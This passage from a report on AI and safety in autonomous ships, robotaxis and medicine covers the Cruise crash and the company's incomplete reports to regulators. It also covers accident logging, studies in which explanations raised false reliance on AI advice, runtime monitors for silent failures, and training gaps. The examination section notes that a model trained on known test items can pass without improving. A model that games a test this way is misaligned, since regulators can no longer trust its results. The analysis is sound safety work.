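Kroll and colleagues describe a case of an incomplete objective in American healthcare. A learned model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients used healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that using costs had introduced it. More accurate predictions would not have solved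 the problem, because the model would only have become better at predicting costs.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company in San Francisco, majority-owned by General Motors (GM). After a serious crash, it paid the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included GM, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

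On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car started to brake just before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and travelled about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

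The car's response to a collision depended on where the software located the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that the software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a sign of a problem. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

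The dragging is better described as a functional insufficiency in perception, combined with a map error, than as the result of an incomplete objective. The car pulled over to clear the lane and dragged the person under it, but its software also had a rule for stopping at once, which it would have followed if it had located her correctly. Neither investigation shows that a commercial decision led to the dragging, though Exponent and Quinn Emanuel were not looking for one. Exponent excluded Cruise's safety culture from its scope, and Quinn Emanuel excluded the company's safety processes.

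Incentives are more visible in the company's response. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise then briefed several groups of officials, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise's filing gives these accounts of the contacts:

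| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out during an online meeting | That afternoon |
| DMV | Accounts differ on which video Cruise played | Ten days later at the latest |
| CPUC | Accounts differ on whether Cruise offered the video during a phone call | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Cruise played the full video several times | At the meeting |

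Cruise's employees did not bring up the dragging at any of these meetings or in the phone call. The city officials learned of it because they saw the car move again and asked. The employees had planned to let the video "speak for itself", although notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that afternoon and the update about a week later. A paralegal had the authority to decide alone whether the update needed new information. Cruise did not add the dragging to its crash reports until 3 November, a day after describing it to NHTSA in a recall report.

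These omissions came after the woman was injured, but they mattered for other people's safety because Cruise kept driverless cars with the same software on the road until late October. NHTSA faced less delay than the state agencies, since it had the full video within a day, and it opened an investigation on 16 October.

Cruise had much to lose from full disclosure. The day after the crash, the DMV's director was due at its offices to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco. GM had invested more than $10 billion in the company since 2016, according to Traffic Technology Today, and its chief executive had once predicted annual revenue of $50 billion by 2030. This evidence is circumstantial. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, misjudgements and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It argued that employees who wanted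 to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video that same day.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that did include intent. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was charged with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and set up a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. The admission makes it hard to treat the written omission as an oversight, but it doesn't establish that money was the motive.

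The CPUC had already fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024), and NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 had added $1.5 million for incomplete reports. Together with the criminal fine, these penalties total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02 percent of what GM had invested. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement.

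Losing its permits damaged Cruise more. The DMV suspended them on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and said it would merge Cruise's technical team with its own. GM cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

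### Recording an incentive as a cause

Accident investigators can record an incentive indirectly, through a finding about safety culture, as US investigators did after an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018. Such a finding can cover how a company weighs safety against its schedule, but only if the investigation's scope includes the company. Both reports that Cruise commissioned were too narrow in scope to cover that tradeoff.

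Safety management audits could catch the problem before an accident. The ship safety management code already requires them of shipping companies, and an auditor could ask who decided to book one tug, what the decision saved and whether that person's pay depended on the saving. But an audit can become a formality. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing risk. An auditor who checks only that a risk assessment exists will not notice that every assessment supports using one tug.

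Penalties for incomplete reports usually record what a company left out, but not why. NHTSA's order against Cruise does the same, but it also includes a more promising requirement. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the safety benchmarks it considered necessary for maintaining or expanding its operations, and any that would require it to scale them back. If Cruise had expanded while missing its own benchmarks, NHTSA would have had evidence of commercial pressure before another crash. GM gave up on robotaxis less than three months after the order, so there was little time to see whether the requirement worked.

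One objection is that incentives are too far removed from accidents to be useful. Every company wants to save money, and most port calls end safely, so "commercial pressure" could appear in any accident report without explaining why this accident happened. A recall can correct the collision software in 950 cars, but it can't remove the company's wish to expand.

Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors rather than a chain, so a factor's distance from the crash is a poor guide to its importance. This answers only part of the objection, because a list of every contributing factor may be no more useful than a chain that goes back too far. A finding about incentives has to identify a particular decision and something that somebody can change. "Commercial pressure" is too vague, whereas "the manager who set the weight for close calls earned a bonus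 for throughput" is specific enough for the port to act on.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every accident report, to give senior leaders an incentive to make the reports accurate and complete. The software update, which was meant to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one, did not address the company's reporting.

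## Opaque algorithms and the loss of evidence

Exponent could explain why the Cruise car started moving again because it had data on what the lidar had detected and where the software had located the impact. Without that data, investigators would have known little more than a bystander. Opacity, the lack of such information, seldom hurts anyone directly, and the woman would have been injured just as badly by a car with no log. But opacity can disable three safeguards that depend on evidence.

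Before approval, an assessor traces each safety requirement to the part of the system that meets it. In an ordinary program, the assessor can usually find the lines of code that meet a requirement, but a trained neural network has no such lines.

A supervisor has to tell good outputs from bad ones during operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for a confident output that is wrong and comes with no crash or error code. On the bridge in the strait, the fatal advice to turn to port would have looked like any other advice.

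Boison writes in the Ghana Shippers' Authority journal that accident investigators need to know why the ship made a manoeuvre, what information was available, and who exercised judgement on what basis. If nobody can say why the software gave its advice, investigators can only partly answer the last question.

### Complexity, secrecy and missing records

A network can be opaque because it is too complex to understand, even if its supplier publishes every number in it. The remedy is to test the network's behaviour from outside and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify, like the monitor that protects the electric car's battery. Developers can also use a simpler model where one performs nearly as well.

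Secrecy is a different problem, because a supplier may understand its software well but decline to share the design, the test results or the list of known weaknesses. Boison warns that ports and flag administrations may have to enforce safety standards on systems they did not design and cannot fully audit. Customers can deal with this in their contracts, and regulators can demand a right of access. Better on-screen explanations would not help much. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* that a tool can summarise its decision for the user while its algorithm stays hidden.

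Even a short, published program becomes opaque after an accident if nobody kept its inputs. Only logging solves this, and someone has to set it up beforehand. (The code for autonomous ships has its own rules on logging and transparency.)

Companies can easily buy the wrong remedy when they can't explain an accident. Suppose a shipping company can't explain its last collision because the recorder overwrote its data after two days. If the company buys software that highlights the objects that led to each recommendation, the next collision will be just as hard to explain.

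### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, investigators need records of the whole path from the sensors to the officer's response:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, with times | what the software could have detected |
| Software and model version, with settings | which program gave the advice |
| Intermediate outputs, such as detected ships and predicted paths | where in the process the error arose |
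| Advice and alerts on the screen | what the officer could see |
| Acknowledgements, overrides and helm orders | what the officer did, and when |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, would add the system's uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised each action. Some designers already build systems whose decisions can be replayed. The agent described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) keeps a history of every conflict it detects between aircraft, the strategy it chose and the resulting changes to its plan. Controllers can step through this history afterwards.

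The collision in the strait shows how much one missing record can matter. Suppose the software has a network that detects ships and a planner that chooses the manoeuvre. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that adds up penalties for each possible manoeuvre, such as those for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departures from the planned course, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. With invented numbers in that order, the turn to port might have scored 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 and a turn to starboard, where a tanker was approaching, 8 + 0 + 2 = 10, so the planner chose port.

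A collision risk of 2 is far too low for a turn towards a fishing boat, and there are at least three possible causes. The network may have missed the boat. The network may have detected the boat, but the software predicted that the boat would move away. Or the software may have predicted the boat's path correctly, but the developers gave collisions with small boats too little weight. The first problem requires better detection, the second better prediction, and the third a greater weight.

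If the ship's recorder kept the sensor inputs and the final advice but not the intermediate outputs, investigators could still recover those outputs by running the same software on the same inputs. They would first check that the rerun also recommended a turn to port, and then look at its list of detected ships.

Now suppose the supplier updated the software a week after the collision and nobody kept the old version. The investigators run the new version on the recorded inputs, and it recommends starboard. They have learned that the new version behaves differently, but all three explanations for the old advice remain possible. If the recorder had kept the list of detected ships, a glance would have shown whether the network had missed the boat, even without the old software. Duplicate evidence of this kind is cheap compared with an inconclusive investigation. (Some laws allow courts to presume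 a defect where proof is too hard.)

Investigators could not fully explain the officer's role from logs alone. Boison asks whether an officer defers to a system because it is demonstrably safer or because the company discourages people from departing from the system's advice. Investigators would have to interview the crew to find out.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Designers often respond to complexity by adding explanations, such as a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. To find out whether these explanations make supervision safer, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because overall accuracy can rise even while people become worse at catching mistakes.

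In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The citations seem to have mattered a great deal when the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians who saw no support in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the assistant kept theirs in only 8 of 23. This association may not be causal, because the physicians judged the sources themselves and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions.

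Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared AI advice with and without written explanations. They asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. The explanations led participants to follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy did not measurably change.

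In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a partly similar result with 240 people who assessed used-car prices. Explanations led participants to follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, although their decisions became more accurate overall. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the AI more readily when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set it to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

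Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They got 48.5 percent right when shown only the AI's answer and 72.5 percent when also shown its written reasoning. The AI alone got 60 percent. Participants still caught fewer than half of its mistakes. The reasoning probably helped because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas a used-car buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price has much less to check that claim against.

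Medical images seem closer to the used-car case. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians, most of them about heatmaps and similar displays. In one study, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. In another study, with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. Results in the review were better for displays that showed similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis, but two of the studies that reported accuracy gains from such displays had only 10 and 16 participants.

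Explanations of AI output have improved performance in some medical studies. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a wider review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

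Users' approval of explanations is a poor guide to whether the explanations work. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. It found that 88 percent considered it important that AI explain its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. Cartocci and colleagues found that heatmaps reduced the workload of 21 expert and student air traffic controllers and made them more willing to use an AI tool, but controllers who experience these benefits can still accept a bad recommendation.

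Ships' officers have taken part in very little of this research. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers a display that compared the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives and showed the criterion on which it did best. The officers found this helpful in encounters with several ships, though it added to their workload. They were less sure that it gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. The simulation assumed that the software had the position of every other ship. In the strait, such a display might have correctly shown that a turn to port kept the ship further from the tanker, while omitting a fishing boat that the network had failed to detect.

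A display of what the system has detected could reveal such an omission. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator where the automation overlooked hazards without warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path most increased their trust, which is unlikely to help when the car has just overlooked a pedestrian.

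Air traffic controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) diagnosed an automated agent's mistake using a display of this kind, which showed which aircraft the agent treated as relevant. They could see that it was treating one aircraft as a risk to another that it was catching up with at only 12 knots. They could diagnose the mistake because they could judge the traffic for themselves. An officer who cannot see the fishing boat on a dark night cannot make that independent judgment.

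### Monitors for silent failures

Engineers can also give part of the supervisor's job to a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system's outputs while the system runs. Yang and Wang tested one on a simulated car with a network that detects pedestrians. They required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

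In both misses, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where the correct label is available, but on a road it would need another source of information, such as a different sensor, to detect that the supposed statue was a person.

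Two papers on robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements report higher false-alarm rates:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang, simulated car | 93.5% | 0 in 100 normal runs |
| *RESCUE* (2026), first robot model | 87.9% | 7.25% |
| *RESCUE*, second robot model | 51.9% | 7.04% |
| *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), one set of tasks | 94.1% | 8.2% |

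Yang and Wang's result is closer to the others than it looks. They found no false alarms in 100 runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent.

A false-alarm rate of a few percent can be too high when failures are rare. Suppose a silent failure occurs on one trip in 100, and a monitor has the rates in the table's second row. In 10,000 trips, it would catch about 88 of the 100 failures and raise about 718 false alarms, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. A person who receives these alarms may learn to ignore them. If the car brakes automatically instead, it will often brake on a clear road. *RESCUE* calculates that stopping the first robot was worthwhile only if false alarms stayed below about 1 percent, given the loss from interrupting tasks that would have succeeded.

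False-alarm rates also depend on conditions. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* keeps adjusting itself after deployment, which held false alarms at 8 to 9 percent in most tests, but the rate rose to 19 to 37 percent when several conditions changed together. Accident investigators would also have to establish the monitor's alarm threshold on the day of the accident, since it may differ from the threshold at approval. ISO/IEC's technical report would probably rule out such a monitor for most safety functions, because the report allows learning in service only where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

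### Does safety require an explanation?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. Regulators accept such medicines because trials show their benefits and risks, and they go on collecting reports of side effects after approval. On this view, an AI system with well-tested performance and good records needs no explanation either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly argues for verification over explanation. It cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations, which failed to help them recognise the bias. (The fall reflects the AI's bad advice as well as the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse.)

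The comparison with medicines works well for a diagnostic tool that makes a mistake in one case in 50, because a trial of ordinary size can measure that error rate. It works less well for a car that is allowed only one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. No manufacturer can test for that rate directly before each release, and a software update can change the product, whereas a new batch of lithium is still the same drug. The manufacturer therefore has to rely partly on an argument about the design, for example that a simple monitor will stop the car if the network fails. An assessor has to understand the monitor and why it would work, but not necessarily the network.

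Explaining every output to a supervisor seems hard to justify unless experiments show that the explanation helps people reject bad advice in that task. The case for keeping records is much stronger, and in one respect software is easier to investigate than a medicine. Investigators with the inputs and the right software version can rerun the encounter in the strait as often as they like, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient again under slightly different conditions. They could make the fishing boat's lights brighter, or move it 200 metres, and see when the advice changes. This might show that the network misses small boats in front of a brightly lit shore, even if nobody can identify which of its parameters are responsible.

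## Insufficient training of people and of models

If the network in the strait misses small boats in front of a brightly lit shore, the most likely reason is that its developers had few recordings of such boats to train it on. The officer of the watch may also lack training, since someone who has followed the software's advice for two years has had little practice at judging a crossing without it. Both are cases of insufficient training, but a model changes only when its developers retrain it, while people keep learning on the job and also forget.

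### What the training data leave out

A coverage gap is a condition that occurs in use but is missing from the training data. If a condition occurs in a fraction f of encounters, a training set of n encounters sampled independently at random lacks it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−fn) for small f. A one-in-a-million condition therefore has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from a million examples and about a 5 percent chance of being missing from three million.

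Rare conditions are so numerous that meeting one of them is not so rare. Suppose ships can meet a thousand different situations that each occur in one encounter in a million, such as a capsized ferry or a barge on a long unlit tow. A training set of a million encounters would lack about 370 of these situations, and a ship would meet one of the missing situations in about one encounter in 2,700. Tripling the data would reduce this to about one in 20,000, although in reality there are always even rarer situations.

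This calculation is optimistic, because a network can seldom learn from a single example and the examples must be independent. A million images from 10,000 encounters count as only 10,000 examples, and there is a 99 percent chance that none of them includes a condition that occurs in one encounter in a million.

The same formula gives how long a test must be. If an event has frequency p, the probability that it does not occur in n trials is e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the event is rarer than p, testers need this probability to be 5 percent or less, which takes about 3/p trials without the event (hence the earlier figure of 15,000 signs). If the event happens once during the test, they need about 4.7/p trials instead.

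Training data that are adequate in one place may be inadequate in another. Suppose developers train a network on encounters from a sea where 1 percent involve small wooden fishing boats. The network misses 10 percent of these boats and 0.1 percent of other vessels, or about 0.2 percent of all vessels. Off a coast where 40 percent of encounters involve such boats, it would miss about 4 percent of all vessels, about 20 times the rate. Buyers there might not find out in time, especially if they cannot audit the software themselves.

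At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings said that Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. She argued that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another. Her general point is sound, but Cruise was based in San Francisco and had tested there for years, so the buses may be a better example of a gap in training coverage than of a change of context.

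Wrong labels do the most harm when they are concentrated in one category. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are scattered, the correct labels for each kind of vessel still outnumber the wrong ones by about 99 to 1. But if kayaks make up 1 percent of the data and annotators labelled every one as driftwood, the overall error rate is still 1 percent, and the network learns to treat kayaks as driftwood. Testing won't reveal this if the same annotators labelled the test data, because the test labels will contain the same mistake.

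### Skill fade and weak understanding among people

Skill fade is the loss of a skill that a person seldom uses. It was among the main worries of the Norwegian ship officers surveyed for NTNU's *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels*, but a survey of worries can't show whether skills fade. Some of the best measurements of skill fade come from colonoscopy, where researchers can compare how well doctors perform without AI before and after a period of using it.

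*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the software. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change.

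The doctors also became busier, which might explain some or all of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after (odds ratio 0.93, 95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different growths. The software also hadn't improved these doctors' results while they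 were using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The software did raise the rate of the seven less experienced doctors, from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. They had learned little from using it, although this is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

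Ships' officers can also lack practice in questioning their equipment. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), a study from Newcastle University, tested 60 navigators in a bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. Each navigator first watched one of two five-minute videos. The "behavioural" video covered situational awareness, complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. The "technical" video explained how autopilots, electronic charts and radar might develop for autonomous ships.

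Twelve and a half minutes into the watch, the gyrocompass guiding the autopilot began to drift, and the ship turned to port by one degree a minute. The display linked to that compass still showed the original course, while a second gyrocompass showed the true heading. Twelve and a half minutes later, an alarm warned that the ship had left its track. The autopilot contained no AI, but it failed silently, as a neural network does when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

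Only 18 of the 60 navigators noticed the fault, half of them before the alarm. The behavioural video made a large difference:

| Video | Navigators | Noticed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Technical | 30 | 3 (10%) |

With groups of this size, the true difference could be from about 20 to 60 percentage points. The study had no group without a video, so the technical video may have made people less watchful, rather than the behavioural video making them more watchful. The navigators also went straight from the video to the simulator, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain after a month.

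The result should still worry companies that leave training to the vendor. A vendor's course is likely to resemble the technical video, because the vendor knows how the product works and has little commercial reason to dwell on how it fails. Boeing, for instance, did not tell pilots about important changes to the 737 MAX. An outside body can check such courses. According to Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026), the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency assessed a private company's course for remote operators while it was being taught in Plymouth. The agency's recognition applies only to the Plymouth course.

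### Taking over where the data were thin

Insufficient training of models and insufficient training of people make each other worse. A model handles the situations that were common in its training data, and people have to step in for the rest. They therefore get the hardest cases, and they get less practice as the model improves.

In a sea trial for *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants acted as an onshore captain responsible for ten ferries, who had to take control when a ferry met an anomaly. Five people are too few to measure how well such takeovers go, but invented figures can illustrate the problem. If each ferry needs help once every 500 hours and the captain works 1,500 hours a year, the captain performs 30 takeovers a year. If 2 percent of them go wrong, there are 0.6 failures a year.

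Now suppose a better model requires a takeover only once in 15,000 hours. The captain then performs one takeover a year, in an unusually difficult encounter and with no recent practice. If half of these takeovers fail, there are 0.5 failures a year. Failures have fallen by only a sixth, even though the model is 30 times as reliable.

Simulator drills can replace some of the lost practice. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends drills with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels at once and emergency handovers. It also notes that there is little historical data on the risks of autonomous ships, so instructors have to imagine many of the scenarios. If a vendor trains both the model and its operators on the same list of scenarios, neither will be prepared for an event missing from the list.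 The omission would then be a common cause of failure in both the model and its human backup.

Rajabally and Wylie point out in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* that people on conventional ships usually have to deal with circumstances that nobody foresaw. Instructors could better prepare the human backup for this job by building drills around encounters in which the model failed or was unsure, and by asking people outside the vendor to add others.

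### Certificates for people, design rules for models

Safety rules treat a person's lack of training as a human or organisational factor and have a well-developed system for preventing it. At sea, that system is the STCW convention of 1978. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* explains that amendments in 1995 added a competence-based code, with one part mandatory and the other guidance. States train and certify seafarers to these standards and report to IMO on how they ensure compliance. A missing certificate is a deficiency that a port inspector can find before anything goes wrong.

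The STCW convention lags behind the technology. IMO's current review has identified more than 400 gaps, and IMO aims to finish it in 2029 or 2030. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) describes one provisional change that would let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea service required for an officer's first certificate. A simulator can produce a drifting compass on demand, a fault that a cadet might not see in years at sea, but the cadet would spend less time watching real traffic.

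Practical constraints also affect how much training seafarers get. IMO has asked shipping companies to provide more places on board for cadets (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers*). The US Coast Guard has proposed dropping six training and competency requirements that exceed international standards because it says they impose unnecessary costs (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Proposes Dropping Six Mariner Training Requirements*).

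Certification is spreading to remote operators. IMO's *MASS Code* for autonomous ships holds them to at least the STCW level. The UK has a voluntary pilot scheme, set out in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*. Under the agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables*, candidates can show competence through approved courses, simulators, practical training or examinations. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* argues that completing a course should not be enough.

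Models have no equivalent of the officer's certificate that an inspector can ask to see. The autonomous ship code's design principles call for developers to prevent "unintended bias" in software, which is one possible result of poor training data. Road vehicle standards treat thin training data as a source of functional insufficiency. The developer therefore addresses whether a model has had enough training as part of the argument that the product is safe.

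### Licensing a model by examination

According to Rajabally and Wylie, a widely adopted threshold is that autonomous ships should be as safe as ships under human control. If that is the standard, it seems natural to examine a model as authorities examine a ship's officer or an airline pilot, and to license it if it passes.

Examinations for people can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. By the 3/p rule, handling 50 simulated encounters correctly shows only that a person or model fails in fewer than about 6 percent of similar encounters. Examiners can be more confident in a person because they have long experience with people who passed, and because the person has spent a lifetime recognising objects and will probably slow down when confused. A new model has no such record, and it might handle all 50 encounters correctly but still fail to detect a whole class of objects,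 such as kayaks.

Preparing for the test also affects officers and models differently. The UK publishes its syllabuses for deck officers, most recently in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA deck digital assessment syllabuses* (2026), and a candidate who studies them becomes a better officer. Developers who know the test encounters can train the model on them, and it may then pass without improving at anything else. Examiners would therefore have to keep the encounters secret and replace them regularly. An officer also has a personal reason to stay careful after passing, because authorities can withdraw the certificate. The threat of withdrawing a model's certificate can influence only its developer.

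In other respects, an examination can show much more about a model than about a person. Examiners could run 15,000 encounters overnight, including near-collisions. If the network is fixed, the result applies to every copy of that version, and the network performs as well at three in the morning as at noon. A person's examination shows what one candidate can do on one day, when the candidate knows that an examiner is watching. In the Newcastle study, at least 12 of the 15 qualified officers who saw the technical video failed to notice the drifting compass. Their certificates showed that they could keep a safe watch, but did not show that they would stay alert when little was happening.

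A model's licence would have to expire with each update because retraining can introduce new errors, whereas an officer who takes a course on a new radar doesn't forget how to steer. Repeating an automated examination would take fairly few resources, and statisticians have looked for ways to reuse older evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that carry evidence over from the previous version, assuming the update was an improvement, and others that expand a fleet in stages as its record of safe operation grows. A regulator could use the staged approach as a kind of learner's licence, starting with daylight trips in one harbour.

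Even a large examination has coverage gaps. By the formula for training data, 15,000 randomly chosen encounters would lack a one-in-a-million condition more than 98 percent of the time. Examiners can add rare conditions, but only those they think of. An independent examination would therefore be a useful final check on a model, but the developer would still have to show what the training data contained and how the system handles situations the data did not cover.

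Licensing the officer and the model separately would also leave the handover between them untested. Examiners could test the handover by putting a certified officer in a simulator with the actual software and choosing encounters that the software gets wrong.

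## Unclear authority between people and automated systems

A simulator test of the officer and the software together would need a rule for who does what when they disagree. On the ship in the strait, the officer of the watch was free to reject the advice to turn to port, and would have to answer for the collision. But the officer could not see the fishing boat and so had no good reason to reject the advice. Formal authority, practical control and responsibility had come apart:

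- Formal authority is the right to make a decision. The officer had it, under the master.
- Practical control is the ability to change the outcome in time. It takes information and time as well as a working helm, and the officer lacked the information.
- Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. It fell on the officer and the master.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of responsibility: the duties of a job, a causal contribution to an outcome, legal liability for it, and moral responsibility, which means deserving blame or praise. The officer had a duty to keep a lookout and helped to cause the collision by making the turn. A court might also find the officer legally liable, but it is much less clear that the officer deserves blame.

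The same separation can occur in four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who may decide | Who can change the outcome in time | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising partial automation | the driver | the driver, if watching the road | the driver |
| Handover on request | the car's system, then the driver | the system, until the driver is ready | depends on the law |
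| Distant adviser answering a vehicle's question | the company, through its software | partly the adviser, partly the vehicle | the company, and perhaps the adviser |
| Shore traffic service advising a ship | the master | often the traffic service | the master |

### How long a takeover takes

In a handover on request, the car drives itself under certain conditions. The person behind the wheel may watch a film but must take over when an alarm sounds. Countries differ on who legally counts as the driver while the car is driving itself. The time budget is the time between the alarm and the moment the person must be in control. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds.

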